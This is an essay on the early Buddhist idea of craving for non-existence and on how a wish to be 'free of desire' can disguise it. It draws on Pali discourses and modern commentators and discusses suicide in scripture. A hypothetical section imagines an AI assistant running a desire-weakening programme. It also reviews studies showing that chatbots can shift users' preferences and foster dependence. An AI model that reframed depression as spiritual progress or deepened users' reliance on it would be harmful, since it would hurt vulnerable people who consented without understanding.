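# Craving for non-existence disguised as a wish to be free of desire

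## The wish to be free of desire and why it can mislead

Buddhism, a religious and philosophical tradition that began in northern India roughly 2,500 years ago, centers on suffering (*dukkha*), which includes grief, pain and the background dissatisfaction of ordinary life. The Buddha taught four "noble truths": there is suffering, it has a cause, it can end, and a path of practice leads to its end. In *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion*, which Buddhists regard as his first discourse, he identifies the cause as craving, including craving for non-existence. People who know only that craving causes suffering often conclude that a good Buddhist wants nothing, and "I want to be free of desire" has become a familiar way to state a spiritual aim. A person who craves non-existence can describe their wish in the same words.

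### Craving, and the desire that Buddhism keeps

In Pali, the language of the early scriptures discussed here, the word for craving is *taṇhā*, which literally means "thirst". Anālayo (2009), in *From Craving to Liberation*, describes craving as a sense of lack rooted in dissatisfaction, and retells a conversation that shows how little it has to do with need. A king asks the young monk Raṭṭhapāla why he gave up a wealthy home. Raṭṭhapāla asks what the king would do if he heard of a rich land to the east that was easy to conquer. The king says he would conquer it, and gives the same answer for lands in every other direction and far beyond the sea, although he is already the most powerful man in his country.

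Craving starts from feeling. People want more of what feels pleasant and want to be rid of what feels unpleasant, usually before they have thought about either. The Buddha distinguishes three kinds:

- Craving for sensual pleasure (*kāma-taṇhā*) is the thirst for pleasant sights, sounds, tastes and other objects of the senses.
- Craving for existence (*bhava-taṇhā*) is the thirst to go on being, and to be someone secure and important.
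- Craving for non-existence (*vibhava-taṇhā*) is the thirst for oneself or one's experience to be ended.

In *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, a chapter of the book *Buddhadhamma*, the Thai scholar-monk P. A. Payutto traces the wish for an ending to the same reaction to feeling as the other thirsts. Someone who meets an unpleasant thing wants to escape it or get rid of it. If the whole situation becomes unendurable, the person may start to want some form of self-annihilation.

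The goal of the path is *nibbāna* (nirvana in Sanskrit), the end of craving and therefore of suffering. The early texts treat this as a happy condition. Anālayo cites a verse in which neither worldly nor heavenly pleasures amount to a sixteenth of the happiness of ending craving. A person who reaches *nibbāna* does not become passive. In *Desires*, the American monk Ṭhānissaro (2023) gives the example of the Buddha, who went on teaching people of every sort after his awakening and was happy in the most difficult circumstances.

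Getting there takes motivation, which the popular summary of Buddhism gets wrong. Jayasaro (2014), in *Skilful Desires*, complains that Western presentations have often left people thinking that "you shouldn't desire anything". Payutto finds the same mistake among Buddhists and blames it largely on translation, because readers see *taṇhā* translated as "desire" and assume that every desire is *taṇhā*. He contrasts craving with *chanda*, wholesome desire, the wish to act well and to see things reach a good condition. In one of his examples, Sarah sweeps the floor because she wants the house to be clean, so she enjoys the sweeping as well as the result. Harry sweeps because his mother has promised him sweets. He finds the work irritating, does it badly, and would skip it if he could get the sweets another way.

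In the scriptures, *chanda* can mean any sort of desire, and the Buddha uses it both for the root of suffering and for the root of all things, including good ones. Payutto uses it only for wholesome desire, a convention with support in the later commentaries. The distinction between wholesome and unwholesome desire does not depend on this convention. In a short discourse titled *Desire*, the Buddha describes a monk who "generates desire" to abandon unskilful states of mind and develop skilful ones. This is also the standard description of right effort, one of the eight parts of the path, so a person with no desire at all could not practise Buddhism.

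An old objection to this is that nobody could abandon desire by means of desire, since the path would then have no end. In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, a visitor raises it with the Buddha's attendant Ānanda, who asks whether the visitor had wanted to come to the monastery that day and whether that want remained once he arrived. It had not. Webster, in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, recounts a similar debate among modern philosophers. A. L. Herman held that whoever desires to stop desiring has merely swapped one desire for another. Wayne Alt replied, much like Ānanda, that a satisfied desire disappears. John Visvader thought this naive, because the mind that produced the earlier desires would still be there to produce more. Webster thinks the debate rests on too simple an idea of desire, as though Buddhism were dealing with one thing. That seems right as a matter of logic,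 since using wholesome desire to end craving involves no contradiction. Visvader's worry is harder to dismiss as a point about people, because someone can take up a spiritual goal with the same state of mind they brought to everything else.

### Four people with one request

Suppose four ordinary people each write to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, "I want to be free of desire." The assistant offers each of them the same programme for weakening their desires. It consists of a short conversation every evening, exercises in noticing a want and letting it pass, reminders during the day, and help in seeing the things they want as less important. All four read the description and agree to it.

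One is a meditator who has practised daily for twelve years. She likes her work and her friends. She has noticed that she still spends much of her day comparing herself with colleagues and planning her next purchase, and she would like these habits to weaken.

Another person is depressed. He has enjoyed nothing for months and doesn't answer messages from friends. The few things he still wants feel like demands on him, so wanting nothing sounds restful.

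Some people believe they deserve nothing. They strongly want things, such as a better room or a kind word, and feel ashamed each time. For them, freedom from desire would mean no longer taking up space that they think belongs to other people.

The wish to be free of desire can also be a way to avoid grief. One woman's partner of nine years left in the spring, and she has since read a good deal about attachment and impermanence. She now describes missing him as "just craving" and wants the feeling gone without having to mourn.

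The request and the consent are the same in all four conversations, but the help that would serve the meditator could harm the other three. The programme might remove some of the meditator's restlessness and leave her affections and her practice in place. The depressed man has few wants left, and those few may be what still gets him out of bed or back to a doctor. The person who believes they deserve nothing would receive a daily method of self-denial with a religious justification. That justification is poor, because the Buddha opens his first discourse by rejecting devotion to self-affliction, along with devotion to sensual pleasure, as "painful, ignoble, unprofitable". The bereft woman might learn to stop noticing a loss she has not yet faced.

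No blanket policy handles all four cases well. An assistant that grants every such request may harm three of these people, with their agreement, while treating every request as a warning sign tells the meditator that an ordinary Buddhist aspiration is a symptom. Consent does not settle the matter, since its weight depends on whether the person understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. Real people can also fit more than one category. Someone who has meditated for years can still become depressed, and a grieving person may have a sincere interest in Buddhism. There seems to be no published test of how AI systems handle this confusion, so much of what one can say about it comes from related research.

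### How an AI assistant can change what people want

The problem matters more because conversation with software seems to affect desire, although the best evidence concerns fairly specific desires.

Repeated conversation is the plainest way an AI can change people's preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, with daily reminders. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI for talking about personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (They could choose both.) These preferences hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics. The researchers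 measured only stated preferences and did not check whom participants later confided in. Still, a few minutes of personal conversation a day was enough to change participants' preferences, though they had not asked for that.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) distinguished liking an experience from wanting more of it, both of which the word "desire" can mean. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, self-disclosing and ready to claim feelings. Each weekday for four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version or another. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The relationship-seeking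 versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, a difference that widened over the month, and more inclined to look for AI companionship in future. Over the trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

Wanting that grows as enjoyment fades is close to what Buddhists mean by thirst, though Kirk and colleagues do not draw this analogy. It suggests a possible problem with the programme in the example. A warm assistant that talks to someone every evening about giving up desire could weaken their other wants but leave them wanting the conversations.

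*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a counsellor for smokers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor avoids giving orders, asks open questions, and repeats the client's own reasons for change back to them until those reasons outweigh the reasons for staying the same. A week after one conversation, typically about 19 minutes long, 106 smokers were more confident that they could quit, by 1.7 points on a scale of 0 to 10. This probably overstates the chatbot's effect, since there was no comparison group and the researchers had mostly picked people with low confidence, some of whom would have become more confident anyway. The method is designed to strengthen whatever reasons for change the client brings, so if a person who believes they deserve nothing gave fluent, heartfelt reasons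 to stop wanting things, a counsellor who followed it faithfully would strengthen those too.

Developers are also combining coaching with tools that keep it present between conversations. *Bloom* (2025) describes a physical activity coach that holds many sessions with the same user and uses what they have told it to personalise the rest of the app. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot added to a text-message programme for people trying to quit. This pilot with 23 smokers was designed to test whether the combination was workable, so it is not evidence that messages weaken the urge to smoke.

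*Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of a direct effect on craving from a randomised trial of 93 hospital patients in China with alcohol use disorder. About half had ten sessions with an animated virtual therapist on top of their usual treatment. Craving for alcohol rose in both groups after the patients went home, but it rose less among those who had used the virtual therapist, by about 1.8 points on a ten-point scale at one month and 2 points at three months. Relapse rates at three months did not differ. The virtual therapist used scripts that clinicians had written in advance, so the trial is better evidence for structured exercises than for free conversation with a language model.

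Framing, meaning the words an assistant uses to describe someone's experience back to them, is harder to isolate in any of these studies, but it may matter most here. Suppose the depressed man writes that nothing he used to enjoy means anything to him now. The assistant could reply that his attachment to pleasure is loosening, which would present his symptom as progress and give him a reason to want more of it. It could instead reply that losing interest in everything is a common symptom of depression, and ask how long this has been going on.

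In the smoking and alcohol studies, the participants and researchers had agreed to target one specific craving that almost anyone would be better off without. A smoker who quits loses that craving and keeps other desires. A request to be free of desire has no such limit, and a programme that took it literally would apply equally to the wish to ring a friend back.

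## What the early Buddhist texts mean by craving for non-existence

The Buddha names craving for non-existence in his first discourse but does not define it. It is less familiar than sensual craving or the wish to go on living, and Buddhists have understood it in quite different ways. The narrowest reading limits it to people who hold a particular theory about death, while the broadest includes anyone who wants a bad mood to pass.

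The Pali word *bhava* means existence, being or becoming, and translators usually take *vibhava* as its opposite. Anālayo, surveying the discourses, finds *vibhava* used regularly alongside words for annihilation and destruction. In an email discussion among students of Pali, Bryan Levman was drawn instead to an older proposal by the translator Neumann that *vibhava* here means wealth or well-being, as it can in Sanskrit. The Buddha would then be describing greed that grows from pleasure to life to possessions. Levman also doubted that many people crave non-existence, since even a ninety-year-old clings to life. But he had searched the early texts and found no example of the noun in Neumann's sense. In *More on vibhava-tanha*, the American monk and translator Bodhi (2012) replied that the best guide to a term is how the Buddha treats the same subject in other discourses. He pointed to three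 in which people hope for their own annihilation.

### Disgust with existence

In *Held by Views*, the forty-ninth discourse in the Itivuttaka collection, the Buddha describes people who "hold back" because they enjoy existence, and whose minds do not take to teaching about its cessation. Other people "overreach". They are "troubled, ashamed, and disgusted by this very same being", so they delight in the idea of non-being. They assert that the self perishes with the body, and they call this peaceful and excellent. In Ṭhānissaro's translation, *Itivuttaka 49*, these people "slip right past", and their state of mind is harsher, with horror and humiliation as well as disgust.

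The word "overreach" suggests that the people who do so have got something right. They have lost the fascination with existence that those who hold back still have, but they have replaced it with a fascination with not existing. The Buddha contrasts both groups with people who see clearly, who see "what has come to be as having come to be". Anālayo explains this as seeing it as the product of conditions, without reading an "I" into it. People who see this way then practise for dispassion and for the cessation of what has come to be.

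Someone who sees clearly and someone who overreaches will both talk about an ending, and a listener who heard only that part could not tell them apart. They differ in how they came to want that ending. The overreaching person starts from shame and disgust, and afterwards comes to a belief about death that they are glad of. People do not usually arrive at a theory about death that way unless they need it to be true.

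Translators disagree about the verses that close the discourse. One version describes the liberated person as free from craving "to be this or that", while Ṭhānissaro's describes the person as free from craving for both becoming and non-becoming. If Ṭhānissaro is right, the Buddha names craving for non-existence here as well as describing it.

These people believe in annihilationism, the view that a real self exists and that death destroys it. *Eternalism & Annihilationism* notes that the Buddha never formally defines this view but gives scattered examples of it. A stark example is the teaching of Ajita Kesakambalī, a contemporary of the Buddha, who held that a human being consists of four elements and that fools and wise people alike perish entirely.

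Annihilationists did not have to be materialists like Ajita. In the Brahmajāla Sutta, the first discourse in the Pali collection, the Buddha lists seven forms of the view, which differ in what they take the self to be. One form identifies the self with the physical body, and others with a divine body or with very refined states of meditation, such as the experience of boundless space. According to the translator's introduction to *The Brahmā Net*, all seven define the self in such a way that death will destroy it. Six of them, it adds, rest on meditative experience, so skill in meditation evidently did not protect people from the view.

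Several people who met the Buddha thought he was an annihilationist. Anālayo recounts how he answered one of them, a general named Sīha, by joking that he did teach the annihilation of passion, anger and delusion. A monk named Yamaka mistakenly announced that a fully liberated person is annihilated at death. Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's leading disciples, questioned him until he admitted that he could not find such a person "in truth and fact" even during life, so there was nothing he could say would be annihilated. The Buddha refused to say that a liberated person exists after death, or does not, or both, or neither. His refusal follows from his denial that there is a self of the kind all four answers assume. People were thus already confusing *nibbāna* with annihilation in the Buddha's time, and they included monks.

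### The dog on its leash

The Pañcattaya Sutta discusses theories of what happens to the self. In dhamma.gift's annotated translation, *Pañcattayasutta*, the annihilationists compare people who expect an afterlife to a merchant on his way to market, working out what he will get for his goods. They say that all this talk of what "we shall be" after death is attachment. The Buddha replies that the annihilationists themselves, "through fear of identity and disgust with identity", keep running around that same identity, like a dog on a leash tied to a post.

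However hard the dog pulls, the leash keeps it running in circles. A person who hates who they are is in a similar position. When they spend an evening loathing themselves, they are thinking about themselves the whole time, and the self they want to be rid of seems more solid than usual. Anālayo (2021), in *An Inspired Utterance on Annihilation*, quotes the monk Ñāṇavīra on this point: "Any attempt I make to abolish my existence tacitly confirms it."

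The Buddha also compares ordinary people to a dog tied to a post. In dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, the dog is anyone who takes the body, feelings, perceptions, intentions or consciousness to be the self, and the ancient commentary identifies the leash as that view. So the annihilationist, who believes they have seen through other people's attachment to self, is bound by the same attachment.

A translator's note to the Pañcattaya Sutta identifies the fear and disgust as an aspect of craving for non-existence, and describes the annihilationist view as a result of that craving. Ṭhānissaro's note to the same passage, in *Five & Three*, lists craving for non-becoming among the cravings that lead to further becoming, so wanting to stop existing can itself keep a person in the cycle of rebirth.

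### "May I not be" and "may it not be"

Some people in ancient India seem to have turned the hope of annihilation into a formal aspiration, and Buddhists used one that is almost identical. In Anālayo|'s translation the two begin as follows:

- The annihilationist version begins "may I not be, may it not be for me".
- The Buddhist version begins "may it not be, may it not be for me".

Both formulas then repeat the thought in the future tense, one with "I shall not be" and the other with "it shall not be". In Pali they differ only in two verb endings. *Assaṃ* ("I might be") becomes *assa* ("it might be"), and *bhavissāmi* ("I will be") becomes *bhavissati* ("it will be").

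The Buddha discusses the "I" version in *Parileyya*, the eighty-first discourse in a series about body and mind. A monk wonders what a person must know to end the mind's defilements at once. In reply, the Buddha lists mistaken views, including that the body is the self, that the self will last for ever, and that "I will not be". He calls each a "formation", something the mind constructs, which arises when an untrained person meets a feeling in ignorance and craving follows. In another discourse of the series, dhamma.gift's *It Might Not Be For Me*, he traces the view "I will not be" to clinging to the body and mind. On this analysis, a person says "I will not be" because they still cling to what they take themselves to be.

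The "it" version, by contrast, has the Buddha's approval. In dhamma.gift's *Inspired Utterance*, the fifty-fifth discourse of the series, he says that a monk who resolves on it can cut the five "lower fetters", which include belief in a self, sensual lust and ill will. The two sentences are so similar that copyists confused them. The Pali printed beside this translation begins with the "I" form, but the English reads "It might not be". Bodhi, whose notes accompany the discourse, thinks the confusion arose before the commentaries were written.

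In his notes, Bodhi explains the change from "I" to "it" as a way to avoid implying a self, and Anālayo's earlier book has much the same explanation. In his 2021 article, Anālayo finds this insufficient, because "for me" remains in the second half of the Buddhist sentence, which is odd if the aim was to remove references to a self. Another monk, Ñāṇadīpa, had suggested that nothing else fitted the metre, but Anālayo doubts that the Buddha would have let metre decide a matter as important as right view. The Buddha also says "I" freely elsewhere, including when he describes his own awakening. In another discourse, a disciple phrases the aspiration for full awakening in the first person and then achieves it. Fully liberated people can go on saying "I" and "mine" as everybody does, without believing in a fixed self.

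Anālayo therefore looks for the difference in what the speaker wants to end. He proposes that "it" stands for clinging, especially clinging to the notion of a self. The annihilationist wants to annihilate the self, while the Buddhist practitioner wants to annihilate this clinging. "For me" then makes sense, because the clinging is the practitioner's own. On this reading, the practitioner can achieve the aim while alive, whereas the annihilationist has to wait for death. An annihilationist who merely switched to the third person would gain nothing, because the clinging would remain.

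This is only one interpretation of "it". Bodhi prefers to read the word as the body and mind and the world a person experiences through them, though he allows that the first "it" could mean craving. He also notes that the discourses never explain the formula, and suggests that meditators may have had to fill it in themselves. But Anālayo's argument about pronouns does not depend on his proposal about clinging. Removing "I" from a sentence does not remove the wish behind it, so a human or machine reader who took impersonal phrasing in a message as a sign of insight would often be wrong.

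The speaker's calmness is not a reliable sign either. The Buddha says that the "it" sentence frightens an untrained person but not a trained disciple. The commentary explains that people whose insight is still weak cannot overcome self-love, and think they are about to be annihilated. But someone may also be unafraid because they look forward to non-existence, like the people who overreach in *Held by Views*.

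### Narrow and broad readings

The discourses give a fairly clear picture of the people who crave non-existence, but they leave room for argument about what counts as this craving. It is unclear whether someone must believe in annihilation to have it, and whether it includes a wish to end one's anger or only a wish to end oneself.

On the narrow reading, craving for non-existence is passion accompanied by the annihilationist view. This definition comes from the Vibhaṅga, one of the systematic works known as Abhidhamma (Abhidharma in Sanskrit), in which later Buddhists defined and classified the terms of the discourses. The *Visuddhimagga*, an influential fifth-century meditation manual, follows it.

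A posthumous essay published by Path Press argues against this definition. The author imagines three people looking at a plate of chocolates. One believes the self is eternal, one believes death will annihilate it, and one believes neither. On the narrow reading, he says, they would crave the same chocolates in three different ways, and it is hard to see what a theory about death has to do with wanting chocolate. He also considers the trainee (*sekha*), who has seen the truth of the teaching directly but is not yet fully liberated. Trainees can no longer hold the annihilationist view because they know it is mistaken. If the craving depends on the view, they cannot have the craving, yet nothing in the discourses suggests that they are immune to it.

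Neither argument is decisive. The *Visuddhimagga* can be read as classifying moments of craving, in which case somebody who believes in annihilation may still have an ordinary sensual craving for chocolate. A defender of the narrow reading could also accept that trainees have left the craving for non-existence behind. The author infers from the discourses' silence that they may still have it, which is weak evidence. But he seems right to complain that the narrow reading makes the craving depend on a doctrine, when the texts about these people focus on how they feel. If the note to the Pañcattaya Sutta is right that fear and disgust give rise to the view, then people can have the craving before they hold the view, and some may never come to hold it.

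The same author rejects the popular reading of craving for non-existence as the wish to be dead. He thinks it makes the three cravings an arbitrary list, since one could just as well name cravings for happiness, cleanliness and dirt. He proposes instead that *vibhava* means absence, and that the craving is for all the experiences a person could be having but is not. On this account, a man sitting at his desk always feels some pull to stand up, lie down or read a book. This is an ingenious account of restlessness, but it is hard to reconcile with *Held by Views*, where people disgusted with existence look forward to the destruction of the self and show no interest in doing other things.

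Two Abhidharma texts that survive in Chinese come closer to the discourses, and Bodhi translated their definitions during the same email discussion. The more useful definition is in the *Saṅgītiparyāya*, a work of the Sarvāstivāda, an early Indian school with its own collection of scriptures. It describes a person oppressed by fear, misery and painful feeling, who therefore imagines being annihilated after death, so that illness would be over for good, and finds the thought pleasant. Craving for non-existence is the longing that follows. In the other text, which scholars attribute to the Dharmaguptaka school, a person who firmly believes in a self is afraid and suffering, and hopes that the self will come to an end.

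Both definitions include annihilation, so they give some support to the narrow reading. They also give the reason a person would want it. In the Sarvāstivāda version, the person does not need a settled doctrine, since the thought begins with "suppose". Bodhi uses these texts to show that early Buddhist schools understood the craving as a desire for personal annihilation, and the texts do agree on this. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be, because the Dharmaguptaka school was closely related to the school that preserved the Pali texts.

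They also partly answer Levman's doubt that many people want not to exist. Perhaps few do when life is tolerable, but the Sarvāstivāda text describes someone in pain, and people in pain sometimes wish not to exist without intending to act on it. Clinicians call this passive suicidal ideation.

Anālayo calls suicidal intention a self-evident example of craving for non-existence, but argues that it cannot be the only one. The Buddha lists this craving beside two of the most basic human drives as a cause of suffering, so one would expect it to cover more than suicide. The seven forms of annihilationism suggest what else it covers. Someone who identified the self with boundless space or boundless consciousness would have needed years of meditation to experience either. Such a person probably saw annihilation as a goal to be earned, a merging with some ultimate reality in which the separate self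 would disappear.

Anālayo finds support for this in a discourse on advanced meditation, where a practitioner close to liberation forms no intention towards either existence or non-existence. At that stage, the Buddha is unlikely to mean suicidal impulses. Elsewhere he ranks "may I not be" as the best of the views held outside his own teaching, which would be strange if it were simply a death wish. Bodhi explains in his notes that it ranks highest because people who accept it are not attracted to existence and do not recoil from its cessation. This reading is inferred from a handful of passages, and Anālayo words it cautiously, but it does explain why a craving born of disgust could arise in a calm and disciplined person. On his account, the suicidal person and the mystic both assume that there is a self to get rid of.

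Teachers in the Thai forest tradition, a modern movement of monks known for strict discipline and meditation, apply the term much more broadly. Sumedho's *The Four Noble Truths* (2004) translates it as "desire to get rid of". In Buddhist Insights' *Three Kinds of Desire*, he describes listening to himself think "I want to get rid of desire", along with wishes to be free of anger, fear and jealousy. He counts all of these as craving for non-existence and finds them rather self-righteous. His *Letting go of Desire* (1988) says that wanting to be rid of one's defilements is another kind of desire, and that letting go has to come from understanding.

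Pasanno, in *Types of Desire*, keeps closer to the older wording, "desire for non-becoming or non-being", but people bring him a wider range of questions. *Craving not to become*, an index of talks at Abhayagiri, a Californian monastery, lists several under this heading. One is about thinking "I am this way and I don't want to be this way". Others concern a student's secret hope that painful thoughts will go away, a tendency to push the world away and feel that enjoyment is wrong, and how to support a friend who wants to die. In one of these sessions, Pasanno says of people who push the world away, "One gives it power when one is afraid of it", which could also explain the dog and its post.

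The broad reading is useful in practice because a meditator who waits for an explicit wish not to exist will miss the small daily rejections that may lead up to one. Payutto also places the small rejections and the large one on a continuum. But as a definition, "desire to get rid of" is too broad. It would include the wish for a headache to stop, and the desire to abandon unskilful states of mind that belongs to right effort. Sumedho is presumably objecting to the hostility in such wishes, since he warns against hating oneself for having these thoughts, and hostility is worth noticing wherever it occurs. The texts about annihilation, though, describe people who have turned against existence as a whole, and a term that applies equally to them and to someone with a headache is not much help in telling who is in danger.

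The meaning given at the outset, a thirst for an end to oneself or to one's experience, lies between these extremes and is the most useful for the rest of this report. It doesn't require any particular belief about death, because the discourses and the Sarvāstivāda definition trace the craving to suffering and disgust. Like Anālayo's reading, it can include a serene wish to dissolve into something greater as well as a desperate one. The urge to be rid of a particular feeling or trait is aversion, which can grow into this craving but often does not.

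Of the four people who wanted to be free of desire, the experienced meditator wants certain habits to weaken but does not object to being alive. The bereft woman wants one feeling gone, which Sumedho would probably call craving for non-existence but which counts here as aversion. The person who feels ashamed of wanting anything is closer to those who overreach in *Held by Views*, and would be closer still if the shame became shame at existing. The depressed man's case depends on what he means by rest. He may want a break from demands that have become too heavy, or he may want to stop existing so that nothing can be demanded of him, and we can't tell which from his request alone.

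## How a wish to end craving can itself be craving

If craving for non-existence is one of the causes of suffering, then some people who try to escape suffering by giving up desire will make it worse. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Craving causes suffering.
2. The wish for oneself or one's experience to end is a craving.
3. Some wishes to be free of desire are wishes for oneself or one's experience to end.

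It follows that some wishes to be free of desire cause suffering. The first two premises come from the Buddha's first discourse, so a Buddhist can hardly reject them. The third is a claim about people, and the early scriptures contain at least one likely example. Anālayo mentions a nun named Sīhā, whose sensual passion gave her no peace for years and brought her to the verge of suicide, though she survived. She presumably wanted at first to be rid of her passion, and later came close to wanting to die. Anālayo also points to a list of cravings that includes "craving for cessation". The Buddha uses the same Pali word for cessation, *nirodha*, for the end of suffering, so people can evidently crave even something that shares its name with the Buddhist goal.

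The conclusion applies only to some wishes to end craving, because a person can wish to stop wanting without wishing to stop experiencing. Anālayo cites the report of a young brahmin who studied the Buddha's behaviour closely and noticed that he tasted his food without any passion for the taste. If the brahmin was right, desire can end while experience continues. Even if wanting ran through all experience, so that the two always ended together, someone could want the end of desire without wanting the end of experience, as a patient can want a bad tooth out without wanting a sore jaw.

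Payutto considers it a mistake to treat every desire as craving. If every desire were craving, an experienced meditator's wish to end craving would be as harmful as anyone else's, and nobody could want to leave suffering behind without adding to it. Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, taught that a person can want this without adding to their suffering.

### Relying on craving to abandon craving

In *The Nun*, a nun sends Ānanda word that she is very ill and asks him to visit. Her illness appears to be a pretext, since she covers her head when she sees him coming and later apologises for behaving foolishly. A note in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya* summarises a Chinese version in which she exposes her body as he approaches. Ānanda tells her that food, craving, conceit and sexual intercourse bring the body into being, and that one abandons craving by relying on craving. In his example, a monk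 hears that another monk has reached liberation "right in the here & now" and hopes to do the same, and this craving later helps him abandon craving. Conceit can help in a similar way if the monk thinks, "Then why not me?"

Ānanda also says that a monk abandons food by relying on food, presumably meaning that he abandons attachment to food, since liberated monks still ate. But he makes no such allowance for sex, which a monk has to give up outright. So his teaching does not imply that every desire can be used to overcome itself, and someone who craves non-existence cannot cite it as permission to follow that craving. The monk in his example also wants something that another living person already has.

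Ānanda also discussed this subject with the brahmin Uṇṇābha, who objected that nobody can abandon desire by means of desire. The Pali in Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15* shows that they were talking about *chanda*, which can be wholesome, so their conversation does not prove anything about craving. But when Ānanda speaks to the nun, he says *taṇhā* (craving). Anālayo calls this use "tantalizing" and notes that the *Nettipakaraṇa*, a later Pali guide to interpretation, explicitly divides craving into wholesome and unwholesome kinds.

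If some craving leads out of suffering, the first premise, that craving simply causes suffering, seems wrong. One could reply that Ānanda was speaking loosely to make a memorable point. Alternatively, both statements can be true if a craving can hurt the person who has it and still lead them towards ending it.

Ānanda's conversation with Uṇṇābha suggests how this might work. In Ṭhānissaro's translation of the *Brahmana Sutta*, Ānanda asked about Uṇṇābha's desire to come to the park where they met, and about the effort, attention and judgement it took to get there. All of these subsided once Uṇṇābha arrived. A liberated person's desire for liberation subsides in the same way, along with the effort and thought that went into it. The king who would conquer one country after another never arrives in this sense. Neither does a person who craves non-existence, since anyone who notices having arrived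 still exists. Their craving can fade for other reasons, as when the pain behind it eases or somebody helps them, but not from the satisfaction of getting what they wanted.

Anālayo takes Ānanda's lesson to be that people have to go gradually, replacing unwholesome cravings with wholesome ones long before they can do without either. He illustrates the difficulty with a story about Sakka, king of the gods, who asked the Buddha how to become free by ending craving. The Buddha told him that nothing is worth holding on to. This was the right answer, but it did not change what Sakka wanted, and he went back to heaven and carried on amusing himself with his maidens until a monk made his palace shake. In his study guide on desire, Ṭhānissaro says that skilful desires weaken unskilful ones by producing more satisfaction, without repression. Trying to force desire out with nothing better to put in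 its place is not the method he describes.

Wanting liberation can be painful. In *An Analysis of the Six Sense-Media*, the Buddha describes a person who has seen that everything they perceive changes and passes away, and who longs to reach the state that the noble ones live in now. He calls the resulting sadness "renunciation-based distress". "House-based distress", by contrast, comes from lacking the pleasant things one wants or remembering having lacked them. The Buddha tells his monks to use renunciation-based distress to overcome the house-based kind, then to overcome renunciation-based distress through the happiness that comes with insight, and later to leave that happiness behind for equanimity. He does not tell the person who longs for liberation to stop, and the translator warns against trying to cure the distress by giving up one's goals.

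A wish to be free of desire may therefore hurt and still be wholesome. The absence of pain isn't a good sign in itself, either. In the same discourse, the Buddha describes the equanimity of a "foolish, deluded person" who happens to feel neutral about something and has understood nothing. Ṭhānissaro mentions a Thai forest master who called a similar state the equanimity of a cow. So in the argument about craving, "causes suffering" has to mean more than "feels bad". The Buddha claims that craving keeps suffering going, and longing for liberation apparently hurts without doing that.

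### Ṭhānissaro's strategic answer

Many writers have tried to resolve the paradox by defining non-existence so that the desire for *nibbāna* does not count as a desire for it. Ṭhānissaro (2008), in *The Paradox of Becoming*, thinks the Buddha's own solution was strategic. He translates *bhava* as "becoming" and explains it as taking on an identity in a world defined by some desire. A painter, a skier and a miner can see the same mountain differently because the painter wants beauty, the skier adventure and the miner wealth. A painter who tires of painting and becomes a miner only exchanges one set of troubles for another.

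Ṭhānissaro explains the mechanism with the Buddha's comparison to planting. A person's past and present actions are the field, consciousness is the seed, and craving is the moisture that lets the seed grow. The mind waters the seed when it fastens on something it likes, but also when it fastens on something in order to destroy it. Someone who wills their own destruction therefore takes on a new identity, as a destroyer. Ṭhānissaro believes this happens both from moment to moment and from one life to the next. A reader who does not believe in rebirth can still accept that it happens from moment to moment.

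Refusing to act does not solve the problem. In the Buddha's time the Jains, another religious movement, tried to burn off the effects of past actions by enduring painful practices and avoiding new actions. Some of them told the Buddha, when he asked, that they felt sharp pain when they strove fiercely and no such pain when they did not. So some of their pain came from what they were choosing to do at the time. Ṭhānissaro adds that even calm endurance is an action a person can become attached to.

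According to Ṭhānissaro, the Buddha instead deliberately created one kind of becoming, a deep meditative absorption called *jhāna*. In this state the mind is steady enough to watch things arise and pass away without feeding or fighting them. When the other forms of becoming have faded, the meditator lets go of this one too. Ṭhānissaro first got the idea from the autobiography of a Thai teacher, Ajaan Lee. A senior monk had asked Lee why, if the aim was to do away with becoming, he taught people to create more of it by stilling their minds. Lee answered that doing away with becoming takes knowledge, which has to come from becoming.

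The same book discusses a conversation about monks who reach equanimity through the impersonal aspiration that begins "may it not be". Ānanda asks whether such a monk is fully liberated, and the Buddha says that one might be and another might not. A monk who relishes his equanimity is still clinging, though to the most refined thing there is to cling to. Another who has used the same words and done the same practice, but does not hold on to the equanimity, is free. The first monk's clinging is what John Visvader feared when he argued that the mind that produced the old desires would go on to produce new ones. The Buddha evidently thought this could happen even to very accomplished meditators, but that they could avoid it.

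The strategic answer is more convincing than a purely verbal one because it explains how two people with the same stated goal can fare differently. But Ṭhānissaro still has to define which desires belong to the strategy, and his test is whether they help a meditator observe becoming without adding to it. An outsider would find that hard to judge, and so might the meditator, since the monk who relished his equanimity may well have thought he had finished.

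### The monks of Vesālī

In *At Vesālī*, an early Buddhist scripture, the Buddha praises meditation on the unattractiveness of the body (*asubha*), in which the meditator considers the body's parts without the beauty people usually see in them. He then goes into seclusion for two weeks. The monks devote themselves to the practice and come to feel "ashamed, repelled, & disgusted" with their bodies. Many die by suicide or are killed by others at their own request. When the Buddha returns, he asks Ānanda why there are so few monks. Ānanda tells him what happened and asks him to teach another method.

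The original practice was orthodox. In *Unattractiveness*, the Buddha includes it in a painful but legitimate way to progress. In *AN 9.3 Meghiya Sutta*, he prescribes it as a remedy for greed, just as he prescribes love for hatred and mindfulness of breathing for too much thinking. But a remedy for greed is unsuitable for someone who already hates what they are looking at. Nobody knows what state the monks were in when they began, but by the end they needed a different remedy.

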